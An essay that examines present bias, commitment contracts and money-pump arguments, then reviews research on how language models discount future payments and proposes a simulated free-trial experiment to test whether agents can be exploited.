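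Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalised them for missing a target. Many accepted contracts to go more often, but about half of these people also accepted contracts to go less often, which is hard to explain as a wish for more self-control. How present-biased members were, or believed they were, had little to do with whether they accepted. When Carrera and colleagues made members more aware of their inconsistency, fewer wanted a contract, as the example of the $3 fine would suggest. They estimate that offering the contracts made members worse off overall, and that paying people for each visit would have been a better way to raise attendance by the same amount.

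Demand for commitment is therefore a poor measure of foresight. Instead of paying for a penalty, someone who foresees her behaviour can protect herself more simply by refusing a bad contract, as many of the newspaper's readers did.

### Whether experience teaches it

Experienced payday borrowers forecast their own borrowing better than new borrowers did, mainly because they expected to borrow more. They did not borrow much less. This suggests that people learn, but the study did not follow the same people over time. Allcott and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which they take from Laibson. People with strong present bias may find that payday loans leave them worse off, and give up borrowing without ever understanding why. The experienced group would then contain fewer such people, even if nobody had learned to predict their own behaviour.

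An experiment by Bertrand and Morse, which Allcott and colleagues cite, supports the idea that new borrowers lack information. First-time borrowers who learned about the fees and how often people borrow again went on to borrow less. Knowing how other people behave seems to make up for some of the experience that new borrowers lack.

People may not apply what they learn about one choice to others. Experienced payday borrowers predicted their ordinary borrowing correctly, but with the $100 reward on offer, their forecasts were as far off as those of inexperienced borrowers. They therefore overestimated the reward's effect by more. In Sial and colleagues' study, people who had been gym members for nearly three years still expected to go more often than they did. Allcott and colleagues suggest that payday borrowing is easier to learn from because the stakes are high and the feedback is clear.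 A borrower who expected to be out of debt has to return to the shop and pay another fee, whereas a gym member who misses a workout gets no reminder of what she predicted.

In the newspaper experiment, Miller and colleagues let φ differ between sophisticated and naive readers, and estimated it at 90 per cent for the sophisticated and 48 per cent for the naive. They suggest that people who most often fail to cancel have had the most opportunity to notice that they do. But the estimate for naive readers is very imprecise, ranging from 14 to 84 per cent, so the two groups may be equally inert.

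Even if borrowers learn from experience to foresee their own behaviour, the learning can be expensive. The lender charges Indiana's legal maximum, which is about $53 on an average loan of $373. A borrower who needs four loans to learn how often she will return has paid about $214 in fees by then.

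## Whether these losses amount to a money pump

Philosophers use the money pump to argue that preferences are irrational if they would lead someone to trade herself willingly into a sure loss. The argument has strict conditions, and naive present-biased customers do not clearly meet them. A gym or lender that profits from these customers may therefore not be charging them for their inconsistency in the sense the argument requires.

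The argument helped shape what economists count as rational. According to *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023), Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson refused to treat constant-rate discounting as a requirement of rationality. Within a few decades most economists accepted it as a requirement, after Strotz and others showed that any other pattern can lead to preference reversals and so to exploitation.

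### The argument and its conditions

Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that to show a preference is irrational, one must describe a possible situation in which an otherwise rational person with that preference pays for something she could have kept for free. She must also have known in advance which offers were coming. The amount she loses doesn't matter, because paying at all is the sign of irrationality.

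Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives a deliberately extreme example about discounting. Alice can look forward to 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she counts a Thursday unit as 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, but on Tuesday she counts it as only 0.2. On Monday a trader offers her 30 extra units on Thursday for 20 of her Wednesday units. On Tuesday he offers her 10 extra units on Wednesday for 40 of her Thursday units. We can work out what each combination is worth to her on each day:

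| What Alice does | Wednesday | Thursday | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses both trades | 60 | 60 | 108 | 72 |
| Takes only the first | 40 | 90 | 112 | 58 |
| Takes only the second | 70 | 20 | 86 | 74 |
| Takes both | 50 | 50 | 90 | 60 |

On Monday the first trade gains her 4 units whatever she does on Tuesday, and on Tuesday the second trade gains her 2 units whatever she did on Monday. So she takes both, and ends up with less on each day than she started with. Ahmed thinks this is at least a reason to call her preferences irrational.

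The example works only if Alice's preferences are time-invariant, meaning that she always weighs a given delay the same way from the same distance. Ahmed describes someone who is unsure how dangerous her life is. She discounts the near future steeply and the distant future less steeply, which looks like present bias. But each day she survives gives her reason to think her life is less dangerous, so she grows more patient and never reverses her plans. Callender goes further and argues that discounting at a changing rate is often rational.

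The trader must also know no more than the agent does, a condition that Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, considers essential. Suppose a hiker expects sun tomorrow, but a trader knows that it will rain. Today he sells her sun cream for her raincoat and a dollar. Tomorrow he sells her the raincoat back for the sun cream and another dollar. Her preferences are consistent, but she has lost $2 for certain and gained nothing, because the trader knew it would rain and she didn't.

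Rabinowicz adds that if the exploiter needs to know the agent's state of mind to design his offers, the agent must know it too. He is writing about bets and degrees of belief, but for a present-biased customer the equivalent is knowing her own β.

### What a gym can predict

A naive gym member does not have that knowledge. The club can see from its records that people like her come about four times a month, while she may expect to come nine times. By Rabinowicz's condition, her loss does not prove that her preferences are irrational, and neither does the hiker's. The same is true of the naive agent in the three-day pump, who lost on every day because she wrongly expected to keep to her first exchange.

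We can separate false belief from inconsistency by returning to the example of the gym with free visits. A workout brings a delayed benefit of $12, and the effort is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $20. Ann has no present bias, but workouts will tire her twice as much as she expects, so her effort will actually cost anything from $0 to $40. Beth is the sophisticated customer from the earlier example, who has a β of ½ and knows it. The table repeats her figures and those of the naive customer. As before, each visit costs the gym $6, and the gym charges each customer the most she will pay.

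| Customer | Expected chance of going | Actual chance | Fee | What the contract is worth | Gym's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: consistent, too optimistic | 60% | 30% | $3.60 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Beth: inconsistent, accurate | 30% | 30% | $2.70 | $2.70 | $0.90 |
| Naive customer | 60% | 30% | $3.60 | $2.70 | $1.80 |

Ann and the naive customer look identical in the gym's accounts. Ann overpays although she is consistent, while Beth, who is inconsistent, pays exactly what the contract is worth to her. This is the strongest argument that the gym exploits a false belief. It agrees with Eliaz and Spiegler's result that a firm's extra profit comes from disagreeing with the customer about her future behaviour.

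There is also a good case for blaming the losses on the inconsistency. The naive customer believes that her β is 1, and someone without present bias believes the same about herself and loses nothing. The naive customer's belief is false only because she is present-biased. Unlike the hiker, she also has a lifetime of evidence about how often she keeps her resolutions. If she ignores that evidence, the gym's greater knowledge seems a weak excuse.

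Some philosophers would not excuse the naive member. Gustafsson notes that Rachael Briggs replaces the equal-knowledge condition with the condition that the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. The gym meets this condition, because it charges what the contract states and only the member's own behaviour surprises her. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) examine a related dispute about people who are uncertain of their own degrees of belief. They find that the dispute depends on whether we know that such people still act reliably on those beliefs. A naive member acts reliably on a present bias she is unaware of, so one could argue by analogy that the gym may take advantage of it.

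These points show that Beth's present bias helps to cause her loss. But the philosophical argument has to show that her preferences would cost her money even if she understood them, and under this contract they would not. So her false belief better explains the loss from gym fees. Not every false belief costs money, though. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) shows that a bookie can exploit people who react too strongly to new information, but not those who react too weakly. Similarly, lenders in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model gain nothing from a borrower who underestimates her self-control.

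### Looking ahead

Beth was safe from the gym, but a trader might still exploit someone who knows herself as well as she does. Ahmed remarks that foresight would make no difference to Alice, but this is true only if the trader will make Tuesday's offer whether or not she accepts Monday's. In that case, she knows she will accept Tuesday's offer, so refusing Monday's would lead to an outcome worth only 86 to her, compared with 90 if she accepts both. She therefore knowingly takes both trades. If Tuesday's offer depends on her accepting Monday's, she can refuse on Monday and keep an outcome worth 108.

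The monopolist in the three-day example had no such power over the sophisticated agent, because each day he made whatever offer was most profitable. Alice's trader succeeds by fixing his second offer in advance. Rabinowicz calls this kind of exploiter persistent. Ordinary markets can have a similar effect without anyone planning it, since a customer who turns down one credit card will still get another offer in the post next month.

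Foresight also doesn't make a person's choices coherent. Peter Hammond argued in 1976 that someone with changing tastes, whether naive or sophisticated, is likely to make choices that match no preference relation, according to his abstract in *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*. In the film coupon example from the first section, the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on successive Saturdays, and the sophisticated agent with a β of ½ uses her coupon on the first. Suppose the cinema closes on the second Saturday. On the first Saturday she then compares 3 with half of 8, because she expects to use the coupon on the third, and so she waits. Removing a film she was never going to see has changed her choice from the film worth 3 to the one worth 8.

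The naive agent is no more coherent. Offered only the first three films, she sees the one worth 5. If we add a fourth film worth 13, she sees the one worth 8. So we can't discover what is good for either agent just by looking for the ranking behind her choices.

### Keeping to a plan

Alice would do better to decide on Monday to refuse both offers and then keep to that plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice. On Rabinowicz's reading, McClennen justifies the plan as a reasonable compromise that benefits all of a person's earlier and later selves. Alice's case fits this description well. On Monday she values refusing both offers at 108 and taking both at 90, and on Tuesday she values them at 72 and 60.

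The difficulty comes on Tuesday, when she has already refused the first trade and can gain 2 units by accepting the second. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson examines several accounts of how a plan could hold her back, and rejects them all:

- If she refuses although she prefers to accept, she acts against a preference that already includes everything she cares about, which he considers irrational.
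- If making the plan changes her preferences, she escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences that the argument criticises.
- If the plan leaves her unable to accept, it works like a lock, and she needed a way of buying or building that lock on Monday.
- If she values keeping her plans for its own sake, he sees no reason why she should, since the mere fact that she once made a decision gives her no reason to stick to it.

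A milder rule, to follow a plan unless she prefers not to, is no use to her because on Tuesday she prefers not to follow the plan.

The third and fourth objections seem weaker for people than for the idealised agents Gustafsson has in mind. Many people care about keeping a resolution, and someone who breaks one may find the next harder to keep. But a person who could reliably keep to her plans would never have had a problem with the gym, and naive customers already believe they can keep to theirs.

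Rabinowicz draws a more modest conclusion from money pumps. In his examples, a competent agent loses only if she decides on each offer separately. If she could settle the whole sequence at once, she would reject it. He therefore thinks the arguments support the conditional advice that people should have consistent preferences if they are going to decide things one at a time. Most people have to decide that way over months and years, so he considers the advice more useful for choices spread over time than for choices made all at once.

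Alice's table also suggests a defence of her preferences, because it has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here the players are Alice on Monday and Alice on Tuesday. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a bad result of this kind doesn't prove two separate people irrational, so it shouldn't prove one person irrational at two different times. Gustafsson replies that the agent in his money pumps has the same preferences throughout, so her earlier and later selves have no conflict of interest and ought to be able to coordinate. That reply doesn't work for present bias, because a present-biased person's earlier and later selves do have conflicting preferences. The money pump is therefore a weaker argument against present bias than against the preferences Gustafsson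 discusses.

### Paying for commitment

Someone who cannot rely on herself to follow her plans may pay for a commitment device. Schelling (1980) gives the example of Christmas savings plans, which neighbourhood banks offered to people who found it hard to save. Such a device can protect her from her later choices, but its price can itself be a sure loss.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that shows why. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and currently holds A. She knows that she will face up to three choices:

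1. She can pay a penny and keep A for good, or refuse and go on.
2. She can take B for good, or refuse and go on.
3. She can choose between C and A.

She would take C at the third choice. Knowing this, she would take B at the second, because she prefers B to C. Her first choice is therefore between B and A less a penny, and she pays the penny. Earlier pumps assumed she would trust herself to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. This one avoids that doubtful assumption because every choice she is supposed to make ends the sequence. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) have since built a pump without the assumption for people who dislike bets with unknown odds.

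A present-biased customer can lose in a similar way. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that gym visits are free but the effort of a workout is always as bad for Beth as losing $10, so she goes only if she faces a fine. A firm offers to fine her $5 if she doesn't go tomorrow, and charges 50 cents today for the contract. She accepts because tomorrow's workout is worth $1 to her today. She then goes to the gym and avoids the fine, but she has paid 50 cents for a workout she could have had for free.

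Unlike the naive gym member, Beth meets the equal-knowledge condition, because she understood the contract, predicted her own behaviour correctly and knew everything the firm knew. The philosopher Isaac Levi would still deny that she was irrational. According to Rabinowicz, Levi argues that people in this position can predict their later choices but not control them, so they never turn down a better option that is open to them. Today Beth can't choose to go for free tomorrow. In Levi's view, a person like her pays a tax on her preferences, and rationality doesn't require people to avoid taxes. Gustafsson answers a similar objection by saying that the agent's own preferences put the free option out of reach. In Beth's case the obstacle is a conflict between today's preferences and tomorrow's, so she can use Hedden's defence too.

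Briggs distinguishes sure losses that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only "self-doubt", a less blameworthy weakness. Beth's loss of 50 cents seems to reveal self-doubt rather than incoherence, since she pays because she distrusts tomorrow's self, with good reason. However, *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* criticises Briggs's test for misclassifying some cases of self-doubt.

### Which losses count

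A customer can lose money without meeting the definition of a money pump, so we need another standard for judging how badly she has done. Consider a gym member who pays $75 for four visits that would have cost her $40 with passes. If we hold her visits fixed, the only difference between the two outcomes is that one leaves her $35 poorer. Her long-run preferences favour the cheaper outcome, as do her preferences on the day she signs, on the day of each visit and on the day she cancels. She therefore fails even the strictest standard, which counts something as a loss only if all her selves agree. Ann fails it too, so a customer can fail this standard without being inconsistent.

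Missed workouts are harder to judge. When she signs up, a present-biased member wants to make some visits that she is glad to skip when the day comes. Each skipped visit is a loss by her long-run preferences, but the standard of unanimous agreement doesn't settle the question, because her preferences at the two times disagree. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, who criticise policies based on people's supposed true preferences, object to the long-run standard, arguing that a conflict between a person's preferences doesn't show an outsider which ones are real. A member who stays at home may be weak-willed, or her earlier plan may have been too strict.

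The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to judge welfare from choices alone. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the worse one when both are available. This standard can't rank working out against skipping a workout, because the member chooses differently at different times. Nor can it rank passes above the overpriced membership as long as her choice of the flat fee counts, because passes were on the same menu. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside choices that a person made because she misunderstood her options. The member understood the prices but misjudged her own future behavior. If that counts as misunderstanding her options, she lost $35 by their standard; otherwise, the standard doesn't settle whether she lost anything.

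Robert Sugden rejects the search for true preferences. He judges markets by the opportunities they give people to get what they want when they want it, whether or not their wants are consistent. By that standard, a club that openly offers both passes and flat fees has done the member no wrong, even if she picks the more expensive contract. But a club reduces her opportunities if it hides the passes or makes it hard to cancel.

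Beth and the naive member also fare differently by these standards. Beth is 50 cents worse off than if she had gone to the gym without the contract, whichever date's preferences are used. But without the contract she would have stayed at home, and by her long-run preferences the workout leaves her $1.50 better off than that, even after the fee. So Beth, the customer who comes closest to the philosophers' definition of a money pump, gained from the deal, while the naive member paid $35 for nothing.

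## How language models choose between sooner and later

Researchers have asked language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, economists' questions about choosing between money now and money later. Banks already use such models for financial advice, and a model that signed contracts for a customer could in principle lose her money in the same ways she can lose it herself. So far, we know much more about how models answer these questions than about how they would handle a contract.

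The earliest studies, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) and *LLM Economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of the time discounted the future more steeply than people do. Several later studies found models more patient than people. This doesn't necessarily mean that models have become more patient, because the later studies asked different questions, and small changes in a question can reverse a model's answer.

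### How much extra a model wants for waiting

Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, took two questions from a survey of people in 53 countries and put them to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each model had to state what payment in one year, X, would be as attractive as $100 now, and what payment in ten years, Y, would be. In the beta-delta model, the answers satisfy

100 = β·δ·X and 100 = β·δ¹⁰·Y

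Dividing one equation by the other removes β and gives δ = (X/Y)^(1/9), and then β = 100/(δX). Erdem and Ashok asked each model 100 times and used its median answers. By this measure, the models were more patient and less present-biased than people in almost every country.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had a β of 1.13, which would mean that it underweights the present. Answers of $100 for one year and $310 for ten produce this β. Erdem and Ashok also report a δ above 1 for four models, but the answers in their own table rule this out. δ can exceed 1 only if a model's answer is lower for ten years than for one. The models' median answers ranged from $100 to $110 for one year and from $150 to $310 for ten, which puts δ between 0.88 and 0.97.

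The answers look like interest calculations. The median answer for ten years was $259, which is what $100 becomes at 10 per cent a year. If a model also uses 10 per cent for the one-year question, it answers $110 and its β is exactly 1. If it uses 5 per cent instead, it answers $105 and its β is 1.05. These values of β may depend only on which interest rate a model used for each question.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum later. The answers are used to estimate a daily discount rate, k, where A dollars in D days are worth A/(1 + kD) today. Claude and Gemini both had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for people in an earlier study. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth $95 today to the models and $72 to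 the people.

Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, looked impatient when tested with a different method. For each of the 27 questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model changed its answer. The model's median k was 0.018, higher than the human figure, and its mean was 0.076. Its k on the ordinary questionnaire was 0.0025.

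When Qwen3-4B had to write out its reasoning first, it changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, giving the reason that immediate money "can be useful for immediate needs or opportunities". Present bias alone would explain this choice only if β were below 0.05, whereas most estimates for people are around 0.8. The model was more likely repeating a stock phrase about the advantages of having money early.

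In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13, one cent at a time, and the model had to say where it would first prefer to wait. In the answers that the researchers asked models to explain, the earlier payment at which models first preferred to wait ranged from 19 cents down to 14.

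We can compare these studies by working out how much more than $100 each model would want in return for waiting three weeks:

| Measurement | Extra wanted for waiting three weeks |
|---|---|
| Erdem and Ashok, middle answer for one year | about $0.30 |
| Questionnaire, Claude and Gemini | $3.40 |
| Questionnaire, Qwen3-4B | $5.30 |
| Mazyaki and colleagues, explained answers | $5 to $43 |
| Questionnaire, people | $27 |
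| Varying the later payment, Qwen3-4B (median) | $38 |

Some of the spread comes from the questions. On Mazyaki and colleagues' list, the smallest premium above zero for waiting three weeks is one cent, or 5 per cent. But the list doesn't explain all of the spread. DeepSeek, when asked to explain itself, had chosen 15 cents over 20 cents three weeks later. By contrast, no model's median answer in Erdem and Ashok's study was above $110 for waiting a year, and one of those models was also from DeepSeek.

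### What a hyperbola can and cannot show

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how language models discount money over time. Each model chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 paid between one month and five years later. For each delay, the researchers estimated the sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. They then fitted the results with an exponential curve, which represents discounting at a constant rate, and a hyperbolic curve, which represents discounting at a rate that falls as the delay grows.

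The hyperbola closely fitted GPT-4o's answers. As models got larger, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential fitted worse. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without a consistent curve from the main analysis, so the result does not apply to every model they tried.

They conclude that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of the discount curve alone does not show this. Suppose a model chooses $1,000 now unless it is offered at least $1,500 in a year. For a five-year wait, the minimum rises to $7,594 if its curve is exponential, but only $3,500 if it is hyperbolic. The hyperbola gives more weight to the distant future than an exponential through the same one-year point, but a steep enough hyperbola could still give very little weight to next year.

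A hyperbola can also arise without any bias. The model in this example chooses the later payment only if it adds at least $500 for each year of waiting, which is simple interest at 50 per cent. Any model that calculates with simple instead of compound interest will produce an exact hyperbola.

Every choice in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment included an immediate payment, so we can only infer what a model would choose between two later ones. If a model followed the hyperbola in the example, it would take $1,000 now over $1,040 in a month, but $1,040 in thirteen months over $1,000 in twelve.

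### The same day's wait, now and in a month

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models a prompt with two choices: $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. They gave each model the prompt 100 times. GPT-4 always answered consistently. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave the typical human answers, taking the $100 today but waiting for the $110 in 31 days. Llama 3 70B did so in 93 of its 100 runs.

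The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since replaced them. Bini and colleagues also looked for trends across twelve models, asking them this question and five others about preferences. Large models gave rational answers about 33 percentage points less often than smaller models of the same generation, and newer models about 23 points less often than older ones. On questions about probability and other matters of belief, the larger and newer models were more rational. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models' preferences more human-like. But only one of the six preference questions was about time, so the averages across all six are weak evidence that larger models are more present-biased.

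Some models probably have no time preference to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the payments and the delays and estimated how often each model would wait. Any ordinary discounter should wait more often when the reward for waiting is larger or the delay is shorter. Most of the models did not, including several that reason at length before they answer. An estimate of β for such a model would have little meaning.

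### Thirty models and a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested newer models on a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts stated a deadline. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so it was the right answer however patient the model was. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose the $20,000 at least 97 per cent of the time at each of these deadlines.

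Qwen3-4B was right only 24 per cent of the time. A variant, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, was right half of the time. It usually picked whichever option came first rather than simply guessing, so it nearly always changed its answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two options.

The Claude models switch to the larger sum exactly when the deadline reaches ten years. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the models follow a crude rule, but the switch doesn't show whether they do. The larger sum always took ten years, so a model that had correctly worked out which payment could arrive by the deadline would switch at the same point.

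When the prompt gave no deadline, the choice was a matter of preference, and order still affected some of the newer models:

| Model | Chose the ten-year payment when it came second | Chose it when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option was listed second. Across both orders, it chose the later payment 55 per cent of the time, which could be mistaken for a mild preference for waiting. If the options had always been listed in the same order, the model would have appeared either very patient or very impatient.

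GPT-5.4's choices also depended on the amounts. It chose the later payment 62.5 per cent of the time when that payment was $100,000, and every time when it was $300,000 or more. A sensible investor might answer the same way, because choosing $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months earns a return of about 18 per cent a year, and choosing $300,000 earns about 33 per cent. But neither payment was immediate, so β applied to both and cancelled out. These choices therefore cannot be used to test for present bias, and the same is true of Mazyaki and colleagues' list.

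### Whose preferences the answers express

The models received no money and would have had nothing to spend it on. Discounting applies to satisfaction when someone feels it, so it is unclear what a model's choice between hypothetical dollars measures. The model may be answering as a typical person would or as a financial adviser would, and these answers can differ.

Mazyaki and colleagues asked DeepSeek how it had reached its answer. It replied that it had no personal preferences and had estimated the point at which people usually start to wait, and mentioned Laibson's work on hyperbolic discounting. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but imitation would explain a lot. Bini and colleagues took their $100 and $110 example from a well-known survey of research on time preference. A model trained on that survey, or on texts that repeat the example, could reproduce either the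 usual human answer or the one economists call rational.

Telling a model about a bias may not help it avoid the bias. Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of the mistakes people make in risky choices and told the models to avoid those mistakes. The models then answered three questions about risk rationally 29 percentage points less often than when the prompt only told them to think like a rational investor. That simpler instruction had raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points across all six preference questions.

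Asking a model to play a character can also change its answers, though not always as expected. In the human data that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used, people addicted to heroin had a discount rate about twice as high as other people's. When the researchers told the two Qwen models to answer as such a person, the models' discount rates rose by about 60 per cent. But when the larger model, Qwen3-8B, also wrote out its reasoning, it chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 questions. Its stated reason was that waiting might help the person's recovery. In one case it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately.

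Mazyaki and colleagues told language models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before they answer, shifted their choices strongly in the direction they were told to. Some others, including GPT-4o, shifted in the opposite direction. None reliably distinguished between people living in Iran, Europe and the United States.

Someone who can edit the model itself can change its choices more directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that most affect its choices between short-term and long-term options. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity there multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. An operator can therefore partly control a model's time preference, through the prompt or the model's internals.

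### When the date arrives

All of the studies above recorded choices made at one time. Halevy's experiment showed that people's choices at one time often fail to predict what they do later, because their circumstances and patience can change.

The prediction seems safer at first for a language model. If nobody alters the model and it has no record of the earlier conversation, the same prompt will produce the same answer probabilities a month later. So if Claude 3 Opus took $100 today over $110 tomorrow in all 100 runs, we can expect it to do so again next month. Its answers are therefore time-invariant, and since they are not stationary, they must be inconsistent over time.

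This argument fails for a model that is carrying out a plan, because its input will be different when the date arrives. The input will probably include notes of its earlier decision, instructions from its user and a month of other messages. If the notes record a decision to wait for the $110, the model might well wait. A model without present bias might also abandon the plan, if the notes were unclear or its developer had replaced it with a newer version that chose differently.

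Bini and colleagues also put both choices into one prompt. They told the models to treat the choices as separate, but presenting them together may have led to the textbook answer. We don't know whether Claude 3 Opus would have taken the $100 if the prompt had included only the choice between today and tomorrow.

Chance is another complication, because a model's answers usually vary from run to run. Suppose a model chooses to wait for the larger payment 70 per cent of the time, whether we ask in advance or on the day. If we ask it once at each time, in 21 per cent of cases it will plan to wait but then take the smaller payment, which looks like present bias. In another 21 per cent it will do the reverse. A researcher who counted only the first kind of change would find present bias in a model that has none.

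Even random changes in patience can cause reversals that go mostly in one direction. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) explains that someone whose patience varies at random can reverse her choices in the same way as a present-biased person. Suppose she will be able to choose between $50 at once and $100 a month later. When the time comes, there is a three-in-four chance that she will value the later payment at $40, and a one-in-four chance that she will value it at $90. In advance she expects to value it at $52.50 on average, so she plans to wait, but three times out of four she will take the $50 instead.

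### What a seller would need

A seller could exploit a model's present bias only if the model changed its choices between dates, failed to predict the change, and the seller could design an offer around that mistake. None of these studies tested any of these conditions. The researchers did not ask a model to predict its own later choice or give it a subscription to manage.

A model could in principle predict its own choices better than a person can, because it could test copies of itself. Before it accepts a free trial, it could run 100 copies on the later decision whether to cancel and count how many do. The forecast would be accurate only if the copies saw what the model would see on the day, including the cancellation page and whatever else was then in its memory.

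The seller designs the cancellation page, and if the model is publicly available, he can run the same experiment. He could try many versions of the page and keep the one on which the fewest copies of the model cancel. Because he would then have more information about the model's future behaviour than the model has, the loss would not prove, by Rabinowicz's condition, that the model's preferences were irrational, but its user would still lose the money.

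A seller may not need present bias to profit from a language model. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between contracts as it chose between the payments in the table, the seller could list his preferred contract second. He might also charge a small fee to exchange the earlier payment for the later one, then swap the order and charge another fee to exchange it back. At the rates in the table, and if the fees did not affect its choices, the model would accept both exchanges about 78 per cent of the time. This money pump would depend on the order of the options in each offer, not on the passing of time. It would hardly work on Claude Opus 4.7, which changed its answer much less often.

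A model can also lose money by forgetting. If it runs only when its user gives it a task, it will not think about a free trial between tasks. In Einav and colleagues' terms, its monthly chance of considering the subscription is zero until something prompts it. A scheduled reminder would solve this.

### A test with a trial that renews by default

Researchers could test language models for exploitable present bias by adapting Miller and colleagues' newspaper experiment. A model would manage a simulated household's affairs one day at a time. A newspaper that nobody in the household wants to read would offer a $25 voucher for starting a free month, after which the subscription would cost $10 a month for a year. To cancel, the model would have to give up other work that would earn the household $15 that day.

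The household does best by taking the voucher and cancelling before the first charge, which leaves it $10 better off. A naive agent with a β of ½ would also plan to do this, but it would put off cancelling every month, like the naive customer in the earlier free-month example, and pay $120 in all. The cost of cancelling has to fall on the day the agent cancels, because otherwise the agent has no reason to delay.

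The simulated calendar is less of a weakness with a model than with people, since a model gets the date only from its input text. The wording of the prompts matters more, because if they resemble the standard questions about $100 and $110, the model may reproduce a textbook answer.

The test would have four parts:

1. *The plan.* On the first day, the agent says whether it would bind itself to cancel on the last free day. The researchers also ask this question twice on the same day, to see how often the answer changes by chance.
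2. *The forecast.* The agent states how likely it is to cancel in time. It also chooses between the offer above and a free month that ends by itself but comes with only a $2 voucher.
3. *The choice.* On the last free day, some agents get a reminder, some get a reminder with a record of their plan, and the rest get neither. The researchers also vary the order of the buttons and how much work cancelling takes.
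4. *The following months.* Agents that have not cancelled face the same choice again before each charge.

The choice of voucher shows whether the agent acts on its forecast. If the agent has a probability p of never cancelling and otherwise cancels in time, the $25 offer is worth 10 − 105p dollars on average, which is more than the $2 voucher only if p is below about 8 per cent. An agent that says it may well fail to cancel but still takes the $25 offer is not using its own forecast.

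The agent's answer about binding itself shows whether it wants a commitment device. Researchers have treated demand for such devices as evidence of sophistication, as *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes. People may refuse one to stay flexible, but the household in the simulation will never want the newspaper, so flexibility has no value.

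With 400 runs of each version, the researchers could measure the share of agents that cancel to within about five percentage points. The pattern across versions would then point to different causes:

| What the researchers find | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Agents cancel when they get a reminder, but not otherwise | Forgetting |
| Agents abandon a plan to cancel about as often as they abandon a plan to stay | Chance |
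| Agents cancel less often when the buttons change places | Option order |
| Agents plan to cancel, read the reminder and put it off, as they had predicted | Present bias with foresight |
| Agents plan to cancel, read the reminder and put it off, although they had predicted that they would cancel | Naive present bias |

The later months would help distinguish present bias from randomly varying patience. An agent whose patience varied would probably cancel in the first month it happened to be patient, while a naive agent with a steady β of ½ would keep paying until the end of the year.

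The researchers could then measure what a seller would earn. Suppose the agents say they have a 95 per cent chance of cancelling in time, but only 70 per cent do, and the rest pay for the full year. By their forecast, the offer is worth $4.75 to them, so they accept it, but they lose $21.50 on average. The newspaper collects an average of $36 from each agent and pays out $25, so it earns $11 per agent if the subscription costs nothing to supply.

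The researchers would change one thing at a time to find out where that $11 comes from. If the profit disappears when the newspaper has to send a reminder, the agents had been forgetting to cancel. If the profit remains despite the reminder, but new agents refuse the offer once they learn that 30 per cent of their copies failed to cancel, the newspaper had been profiting from the agents' mistaken belief that they would cancel.
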